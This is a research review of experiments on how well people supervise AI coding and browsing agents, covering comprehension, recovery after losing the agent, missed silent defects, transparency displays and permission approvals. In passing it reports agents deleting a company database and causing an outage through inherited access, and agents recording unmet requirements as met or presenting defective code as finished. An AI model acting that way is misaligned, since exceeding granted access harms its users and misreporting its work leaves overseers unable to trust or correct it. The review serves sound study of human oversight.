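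The best argument against applying the lumberjack effect to agents is that the harm they cause often has little to do with the supervisor's state of mind. PocketOS lost its database because a credential allowed far more than its purpose required. Amazon's outage involved an agent that had inherited an engineer's access rights. Narrower permissions could have prevented both, however distracted the supervisors were. The lumberjack effect was meant to explain why people recover badly from failures, so it adds little when they had no chance to recover.

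The evidence from older automation is also a weak basis for predictions about supervising agents. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that it applies even to complex control rooms, and agents are less like the systems studied than control rooms are. The 2014 result is clearest for return-to-manual performance after a breakdown, but this is also the problem that agent supervisors have the most ways to work around.

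People may also adapt. Mitchell and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that earlier tools such as search engines return results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These arguments show that adapting will be hard, but people may still manage it. Their evidence of mental decline includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measured how well anyone oversees an agent.

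Yan's reports show some signs that users adapt. After an incident, several users stopped relying on written instructions and added automatic checks they could inspect. Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had only read about it. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people who are good at noticing failures are also more likely to know they have experienced one.

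Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but think that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue. Their reply is stronger against explanations than against limits on what an agent can do, because a rule that blocks deletion of live data works just as well when the supervisor is tired, provided the software enforces it.

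None of these objections applies much to silent defects. Permissions don't prevent an agent from doing a permitted task badly, and a supervisor who believes the work is finished has no reason to undo it or ask for a repair. The scientists in the biology laboratory caught the fruit-fly error because they were testing agents. A scientist who had delegated the analysis to save time would have had a plausible number and little reason to check it.

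## Do people who let an agent do the work understand it less and cope worse without it?

People who let an AI system write their code tend to understand that code less well than people who write more of it themselves. It is less certain that they cope worse when they lose the system. In one experiment, students who lost access to an agent did about as well as students who had used a less automated AI tool all along. The experiments that found that people did worse after losing AI help compared them with people who had none.

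Those experiments, like the comparisons with unaided work in the 2014 meta-analysis, can't show whether relying on help does more harm as the help takes over more of the work.

### An agent and a coding assistant

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, asked 20 students to program with two tools, GitHub Copilot and OpenHands. Copilot suggests code and answers questions, but the programmer has to run the program and install whatever it needs. OpenHands is an agent that does all of this itself. The students used Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent. They spent up to 40 minutes with each tool, fixing bugs in large existing programs, adding features, or collecting and analysing data from the web. For the bugs and the data analysis, the researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

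The students solved 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = .02). When they succeeded, they spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The agent tasks took 27.9 minutes when the agent's working time is included, so the agent saved the students effort but didn't help them finish sooner.

The accuracy result is more convincing than the time saving. The average time with Copilot comes from only five of the 20 students, and the average with the agent from twelve. The researchers also timed the two tools differently. With Copilot they counted all the time from start to finish, but with the agent they counted only the periods when it was waiting for the student, which left out any time the student spent watching it work.

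Eleven of the 20 students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. Overall, the ratings favored Copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .07). One student said that with Copilot, "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand" what had changed. If this was common, some of the students' understanding came from the same mistakes that made Copilot less productive.

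These results fit the lumberjack predictions for routine performance and workload, since the students also reported much less mental effort with the agent. They fit the prediction for awareness only weakly, because self-rated understanding is an indirect measure of actual understanding. Chen and colleagues didn't take the agent away, so the experiment can't show how well the students would have recovered from losing it.

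### What students knew about their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code or adapt the examples themselves. Both tools used the same language model, GPT-4.1, so the study is a good comparison of two degrees of automation.

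The agent group built more accurate websites and finished sooner. The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code. They couldn't look at their files, but some questions included a piece of the code.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
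| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group did worse on the first three kinds of question. On the second, where guessing would have given 50%, these students could barely recognise their own code. A supervisor can usually open the file and rarely needs to remember how it was worded, so this is less worrying than the group's results on the questions about purpose. Those questions displayed the code, so students couldn't have missed them just by forgetting what it looked like.

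The pattern matches Wickens's prediction that automation weakens Endsley's first two levels of situation awareness. The first two kinds of question are roughly about the state of the code, and the third is about understanding it. The groups did equally well on the last kind, which is closer to Endsley's third level, predicting what comes next. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these last questions may have been too easy, or that students can learn how a website behaves without understanding its code. The first explanation isn't very convincing, since both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

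The agent's users also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files, which contained most of the game's logic, averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 in the chatbot group. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the amount of code rather than from who wrote it. A supervisor would face the same gap either way, because agents tend to write more code.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants, including students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of code by hand and produced another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked the participants to find them. On average, people found 11% more errors in the code they had written by hand and finished the search 20% faster. Because each person worked both ways, the difference can't be explained by one group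 being better at programming. But the participants knew there were errors to find, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed one unprompted.

However, Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between those who had AI help and those who didn't. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

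### Extending the website without the agent

After the questions, Balepur and colleagues took the agent away and gave everyone 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their website. Both groups could use the chatbot. If the lumberjack effect holds, the students who had lost the agent should have done worse.

They did slightly better, by an estimated 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better). The experiment found no loss, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

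The researchers nevertheless conclude that poor understanding made the agent's code harder to extend. They base this on a model that splits the agent group's 3.8-point advantage into three parts: a gain of 17.7 points from starting with a better website, a loss of 20.4 points from understanding it less, and a gain of 6.5 points with no identified cause. When the model holds the quality of the first website constant, the agent group does worse than the other group.

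This reversal is weak evidence of worse recovery, because the agent had improved the first website. Suppose a student from each group starts the second task with a website that meets 80% of the requirements. That is a fairly capable programmer's result in the chatbot group, where students had to do most of the work, but a poor result in the agent group, where nearly everyone scored highly. The comparison is therefore between a stronger chatbot user and a weaker agent user. The researchers adjusted for scores on a background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't capture every difference between the two students.

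The estimated loss from poor understanding has a similar weakness. The researchers randomly assigned the tools, but they couldn't do the same with how well each student understood the code. Students who understood more may also have been more motivated or better at programming in ways the quiz missed, in which case they would have done better on the second task anyway.

The adjusted comparison is also less practical. A developer whose agent stops working still has the code it wrote, and if that code is good enough to make up for the developer's poor understanding, the developer hasn't coped worse overall. The unadjusted difference of 3.8 points is the better estimate of the overall effect on that developer.

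Even so, the second task is an imperfect measure of recovery. Some of its marks depended on the first task, since a student whose game couldn't place symbols on the board got no marks for colouring them. The task also involved adding features to a website, whereas recovery usually means finding and repairing a fault. The agent group had to switch to a chatbot after a five-minute warm-up, while the others had been using it from the start. That should have disadvantaged the agent group, which makes it a little more surprising that they did no worse.

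### Repairing a fault after losing the AI

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a classical return-to-manual test. Seventy-eight novice programmers had 90 minutes to build an application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI. Another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code and add it to their files with one click. The third had the same tool but had to explain each substantial piece of code before adding it. A second language model judged the explanations and responded with guiding questions when an explanation was too shallow.

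Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each person's program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm that a student had enrolled in a course, so the course appeared on screen but vanished when the user refreshed the page. Everyone had 30 minutes to find and repair the fault.

| Group | Score for the first application | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
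| No AI | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| AI | 92% | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 16 of 26 |

The first two rows fit the lumberjack effect. The AI group built much better applications but did much worse, by 46 percentage points, when they had to repair them alone.

However, people with and without AI may not have faced the same repair. When time ran out, the group without AI had met only 42% of the requirements, while everyone with AI had met all of them. A program that meets fewer requirements is usually smaller, so there are fewer places to look for a fault. Sankaranarayanan also argues that people in the two AI groups should have recognised the fault because they had already built a version that worked, but doesn't make this argument for the group without AI.

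The comparison between the two AI groups is fairer, because they had the same tool and produced similar applications. Requiring explanations raised the number of successful repairs from 6 to 16 and added about 16 minutes to the building time. This supports the idea that people recover better if they have worked through the reasons for a choice, even when a machine made it. But before adding code, people had to explain how it handled "state updates", and the planted fault disrupted those same updates. They had already worked through the relevant part of the program, so the benefit might be smaller for a fault elsewhere.

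### Losing help without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of a loss of service. It covers three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked through a set of problems with a GPT-5 chatbot that already had the correct answers, while the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided.

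People who had lost the chatbot solved fewer of these problems in all three experiments: 57% versus 74% in the first, 71% versus 77% in the second, and 76% versus 89% in the third. They also skipped more of them, although in the second experiment that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with the chatbot, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the chatbot group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had help, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the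 first experiment, and the smaller figure is the more trustworthy estimate for fractions.

These are well-run tests of whether a few minutes of AI help can leave people worse at working alone, but they are less informative about someone who has to take over from an agent. Each fraction was a new problem, so nobody had to work out what the chatbot had been doing or repair its earlier work. The people who worked alone had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many of the others had copied answers. Missing that practice could explain the whole gap, without anyone having lost a skill they already had. The low stakes may matter too, because pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for skipping.

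A loss of service outside the laboratory had less effect. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT took the tool away from the whole country. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work. The less experienced programmers improved. Programmers may have coped well without ChatGPT, but they may also have switched to another tool or never gained much from ChatGPT.

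### Learning a new library

People sometimes use AI for work they have never learned to do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

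The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower than the group without AI on a 27-point test (p = .01), and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The chatbot group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes asking the chatbot questions.

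So these programmers showed the loss that the lumberjack effect predicts, without a clear gain in routine performance. The quiz measured what they had learned about Trio rather than what they knew about the programs they had just produced, so it tested skill more than situation awareness. The result still matters for supervisors, because someone who never learned to find errors in Trio code will struggle to check an agent's.

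### Answers, hints and ways of accepting edits

Several of these researchers noticed that people who used AI passively did worst. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of those with the chatbot said afterwards that they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone (77%).

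The experiment doesn't show that asking for hints protects people, because they chose for themselves how to use the chatbot. People who like working things out may both ask for hints and do better alone. The three groups of chatbot users and the people who worked alone did about equally well on three problems before the experiment, but those may have been too few and too easy to reveal real differences in ability or motivation.

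The best evidence that such differences existed comes from the people who had the chatbot but said they never used it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without a chatbot. Both groups worked through the earlier problems by themselves, so using AI can't explain the difference. The non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same could be true of people who asked for hints.

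Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in much smaller groups. The four people who delegated all the coding to a chatbot averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the code averaged 86%. The groups were too small to show which approach is best, and participants had chosen their own.

Balepur and colleagues looked at how students in the agent group accepted the agent's edits. For each method, the table gives the students' average scores on the questions about their code and on the background quiz. Many students used more than one method, so they appear in more than one row.

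| How students handled the edits | Students | Understanding | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected the edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all the edits with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students who reviewed the code file by file understood the most, but they also knew the most beforehand. The relationship remained when the researchers adjusted for background quiz scores, though they describe the analysis as exploratory. Reviewing each file may help, but even these students scored below the chatbot group, who wrote the code and averaged about 84% across the four kinds of question.

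In the second row, students who rejected or rewrote the agent's edits understood no more than those who accepted everything with one click. This is harder to explain if active involvement produces understanding, but the students who stepped in may have done so because they were already confused. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, possibly for the same reason.

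Random assignment gets around this problem, as with the required explanations in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) also used it in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Some could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, and the researchers randomly chose who would give up less of their score for this help. A third group had no help.

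After the help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate (p = .91). But people who had been offered cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for those offered expensive help and 92 for those offered none. Cheap help seems to have slowed people down later without causing more mistakes. The effect on those who used it may have been larger, because about 40% of the people who could ask for help never did.

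### How the results compare with the predictions

The table compares the main experiments' results with the lumberjack predictions. "Better" and "worse" describe how people with more automation did compared with people with less, and a dash means the researchers didn't test that outcome.

| Experiment | Comparison | While the AI worked | Understanding or knowledge | After losing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
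| Chen and colleagues | Agent and assistant | Better | Worse by self-report, not significant | – |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent and chatbot | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| Sankaranarayanan | AI and no AI | Better | – | Worse |
| Liu and colleagues | AI and no AI | Better | – | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | AI and no AI | No clear difference in speed | Worse | – |
| Oertel and colleagues | AI and no AI | Faster | Worse | – |

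Only the first two experiments involved both an autonomous agent and a less automated AI tool, and only one of those took the agent away. There is therefore some evidence that people who use an agent understand the work less than people who use a less automated tool, but almost none that they cope worse after losing the agent. The participants were also mostly students, novices or people recruited online, so the results are little evidence about developers who know their own systems well.

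### Older models and longer tasks

The tools in these experiments are out of date. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the spring of 2025, and the agent in the website experiment used GPT-4.1. The most recent model was GPT-5, but Liu and colleagues used it as a chatbot that already had the answers. The longest task lasted 90 minutes, but by the end of 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

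Agents therefore probably help more now while they work. People may well understand the code even less, since they can get more of it with less involvement. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because people would spend less time thinking about what to ask.

Better agents could make recovery easier or harder. They leave behind code with fewer faults, and a supervisor who loses one agent can often switch to another. But someone who has to take over by hand after an agent has worked for a day may have thousands of lines to understand. The students who had trouble explaining websites they had submitted minutes earlier had only about 125 lines of JavaScript to understand.

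## Do supervisors notice when an agent has done the wrong thing?

Supervisors often miss an agent's mistakes, especially when nothing signals an error. In the experiment that tested this most directly, programmers found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects in code an agent had written, and when they missed a defect, they were usually confident in the code. But everyone in that experiment used the same agent, so it can't show whether people would have caught more with a less automated tool.

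### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks, such as working out what each member of a club owed. An AI agent wrote code directly into the file, and participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand in a task. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

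Each person received correct code in two tasks. In another two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed the checks. The billing program, for example, ignored refunds, so a member who was charged $50 and then refunded $50 still appeared to owe $50. A timetable program merged two classes into one if the second began exactly when the first ended.

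Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects, but the rate varied between tasks, from 1 in 12 for the timetable to 9 in 12 for billing. The average therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how many agent errors people catch in general.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the automatic checks, but in 23 of those they only checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but they misread it in five and failed to repair the defect in four. They fixed the other 26 defects, plus two that they found in other ways.

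In the five misread cases, the programmers resembled Manzey's students, who opened the right readings without taking them in. More often, the programmers went wrong earlier, because in about half of all cases they never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Unlike the students, who had a fixed set of readings to consult, the programmers had to think of what might be wrong before they could test for it. If a program ignores refunds, for example, nothing in it prompts a programmer to test one.

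### Confidence and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they had left a silent defect in place. Their confidence was almost no guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had and 4.12 when they hadn't.

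Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Neither result proves that careful checking led to success. Participants rated their thoroughness afterwards, when finding a defect could have made them feel thorough, and the longer times include repairing the defect.

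Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57% (p = .041). Previous experience with agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few beginners and advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that knowing the work helps people catch an agent's errors more than experience with agents does.

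### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake might make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one task with correct code in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = .046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that the extra care may wear off after a single success, but treat this as tentative because only six people had the task in between.

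Another reason for doubt is that participants who hadn't yet encountered the visible failure fixed 39% of the silent defects. If extra care had merely worn off, the six people should have returned to about that rate, but they fixed only 9%. Most of the gap therefore comes from their unusually poor results. The gain immediately after a failure was only about 11 percentage points, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% versus 39%).

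In the second Berlin experiment, by contrast, one early error kept students careful for the rest of the session. They may have stayed careful because they had learned that the aid could give a wrong diagnosis, which was what they later had to catch. The programmers, however, saw the automatic checks catch a mistake, which could have made them trust the checks more.

Learning what they had missed may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they were better at recognising what they had found. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. One participant suspected a trap after seeing the results, which wouldn't happen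 in ordinary work.

### Would they have caught more with less automation?

The experiment can't show whether the degree of automation was to blame for the missed defects. Someone writing the timetable program by hand could also easily have treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. To find out, researchers would need a second group that faced the same defects with a tool that left more of the work to them. There is some reason to expect that group to do better, since students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot. But people who understand their code better won't necessarily notice an unexpected error in it.

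*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much people left to an agent. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing money or planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action. About half the participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to accept it. Separately, about half could approve, correct or replace each action, while the agent acted on its own for the rest. This produced four groups, from full automation to involvement at both stages.

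Being involved did not make people better at judging the agent. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later its execution, to give a correct outcome. They counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a correct plan or execution, or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups were right about half the time on plans and about 65% of the time on execution.

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions. The agent's plan put both into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless a participant edited the plan. Among participants who couldn't edit it, only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan.

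The overall score for judging plans understates how well people did. One of the plans the researchers classed as flawed, for paying a credit card bill, still produced the right result 78% of the time when the fully automatic agent used it. Participants who trusted that plan were marked wrong.

The table shows how often three of the tasks, and all six on average, ended with the correct result.

| Task | Fully automatic | Person involved in execution | Person involved in planning | Person involved in both |
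|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Change money (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Plan a trip (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Full automation did best when the agent was reliable, and human involvement helped when it wasn't, because it gave people a chance to step in. The fully automatic group had no way to correct anything, so they would have failed even if they had spotted the error. The results therefore resemble the lumberjack trade-off only superficially. Most people who could step in still didn't fix the problem.

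Supervision can also do harm. In the alarm task, people who edited good plans sometimes made them worse, and significantly fewer of their alarms were correct. Involvement also increased the effort people reported and lowered their confidence. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was old even in 2025, so a current agent would probably make far fewer mistakes. The harm from needless edits would then matter more, because more of the plans people edited would already be right.

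### Does it help to show the agent's steps?

If people miss errors because they can't see what a machine is doing, a more transparent display should help. Wickens defines transparency as an explanation of what the automation is doing and why, or a clear view of the raw data it is using. He hopes it can improve performance after a failure while keeping the benefits of a high degree of automation.

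His main example is an experiment from Singapore by Fitri Trapsilawati, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of correct advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, including their altitudes. They resolved conflicts much better than the others when the aid first failed, and slightly better when it was right. They also knew more about where the aircraft were.

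The extra display was useful even without automation, because the ordinary radar screen showed altitude poorly. The improvement may therefore come from better information about the traffic rather than a better understanding of the aid. Wickens also notes that nobody tested the display when a less automated aid failed. The display made failures of a highly automated aid less harmful, but the experiment doesn't show whether it narrowed the gap between degrees of automation.

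The human-factors researcher Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and couldn't conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That leaves open whether particular kinds of transparency help. An altitude display and a written explanation of the machine's reasoning both count as transparency, but only the display gives people something to check the machine against.

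Agents usually offer the written kind, a running record of their plans and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could find errors in such records. Its three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed. The information they needed was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

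The second study compared three shorter summaries of the agent's work. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable, though an agent can take a reasonable approach and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

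The researchers then combined the checklist with links to the relevant parts of the record and compared this display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 answers) with the ordinary display and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from accepting all 24 right answers instead of 22.

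People who caught an error seemed to be faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 without it. This is a medium-sized difference (Hedges' g = −0.65, or 0.65 standard deviations), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may have made no difference to speed.

When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). This result is fragile too, because it comes from 11 missed errors with each display. Some people must have missed more than one with the ordinary display, so the answers weren't all independent.

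The rise in confidence is still easy to explain, because the researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own record and marked a requirement as met if the agent had recorded it as met, even when that was false. A green tick could therefore make the agent's mistake more convincing. The altitude display in the air traffic experiment let controllers see for themselves that the recommended path was blocked. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a test the agent didn't write, or the program's output for a case the supervisor knows, such as a refunded charge.

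### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of agents often stop approving actions one at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

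A supervisor can approve fewer actions without overseeing an agent less, because she can also check its work afterward. Suppose an agent has to edit 40 files. A developer who approves each edit sees it before the program is complete, and can rarely tell whether the whole program will work. If she lets the agent finish and then tests the program, she learns much more about the result. Waiting until the end is a good strategy as long as she can undo the agent's work, but a bad one if a single action can delete the company's data.

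Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more human input. New users can object when the agent asks permission, so they have less need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before 750 sessions. The news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

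Not every interruption means that someone caught an error. In 32% of interruptions, people stopped the agent to correct it or supply missing technical information, but in another 17% it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic didn't measure what share of the agent's mistakes people caught, so its figures show that supervision changes with experience but not whether it improves.

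The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking is useful when the agent can tell that a request is unclear, but it does little to catch a silent defect, which an agent is likely to report as finished work.

Having a person approve each action can be very poor oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. So the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it.

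Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. However, testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached 50 sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. They were also working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

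Anthropic used the study to promote an automatic system that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so also requiring human approval would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). In August 2026 the company made this system the default for most individual and team subscribers, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

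People pay more attention to some requests than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. A plan gives users a natural chance to disagree, because it sets out the whole approach before the agent does the work. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a mistake. In He and colleagues' experiment, most participants trusted the flawed currency plan.

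Approvals and automatic blocking would have done little about the billing program that ignored refunds, because the agent only had to edit a file it was supposed to edit.

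## What would count as a test for agent supervisors?

To find out whether the lumberjack effect holds for agents, researchers would have to give people the same agent at different degrees of automation, let it work reliably for a long time, and then make it fail. Nobody seems to have done this with a language-model agent. Several existing experiments come close in different ways, and researchers could assemble most of the test from their designs.

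### What the experiment needs

The agent has to be equally reliable in every group. Otherwise, people with a coding agent might miss more errors than people with a coding assistant only because the agent's errors are harder to spot, not because it automates more of the work. Griffiths and colleagues avoided this problem because both versions of their air traffic automation missed the same conflicts. Chen and colleagues couldn't avoid it because they compared two existing products. People who used Copilot's chat could also choose among several language models, while the agent always ran on the same one.

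At least one comparison should be between a tool that only analyses information and one that also chooses an action, since the 2014 meta-analysis reported the largest loss between those two levels. Comparing an agent with an assistant doesn't guarantee this. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people usually pasted the task instructions into whichever tool they had and let it write the code. Both tools therefore chose the solution, and the main difference was that the agent also ran and debugged it.

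Researchers need to measure performance both when the agent works correctly and when it fails, because the lumberjack effect involves a gain in the first case and a loss in the second.

In a test for agent supervisors, the agent itself has to fail, which was the main demand of Wickens and colleagues in the dispute over the control-room experiment. It should also fail without warning. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away between two tasks and let people practise with its replacement, which is easier to handle than losing an agent halfway through a job.

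A test has to measure awareness before the failure, because people learn about a system by watching it go wrong. Balepur and colleagues did this well by asking students about their code before taking the agent away, and by checking that the questions weren't easy to guess. Two students who hadn't seen the code answered 38% of a sample of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given about 50%.

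Finally, participants must be able to do the task by hand, or they have no manual performance to lose. Dissanayake and colleagues checked this with a short practice problem that participants had to solve without the agent.

### How close the existing studies come

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. The agent took the same 18 actions for everyone, and seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people had to approve each action. For others, a model reviewed the actions. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something.

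People who set standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than people who reviewed each action, by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The rules were meant to leave people with less to do, so this looks like the poorer performance during failures that the lumberjack effect describes. But people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. The lumberjack effect's improvement in routine performance was also missing. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time after counting the time spent setting them.

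The table shows which requirements each experiment meets. The air traffic experiment didn't involve a language-model agent, but of the older experiments, it is the best template for such a test.

| Experiment | Same agent at two or more degrees | Crosses from analysis to choice | Routine and failure performance | Agent itself fails | Awareness measured beforehand | People able to do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
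| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Not separated | Sometimes | No | Partly |
| Balepur and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Removed with notice | Yes | Partly |
| He and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yan (permissions) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Untested |
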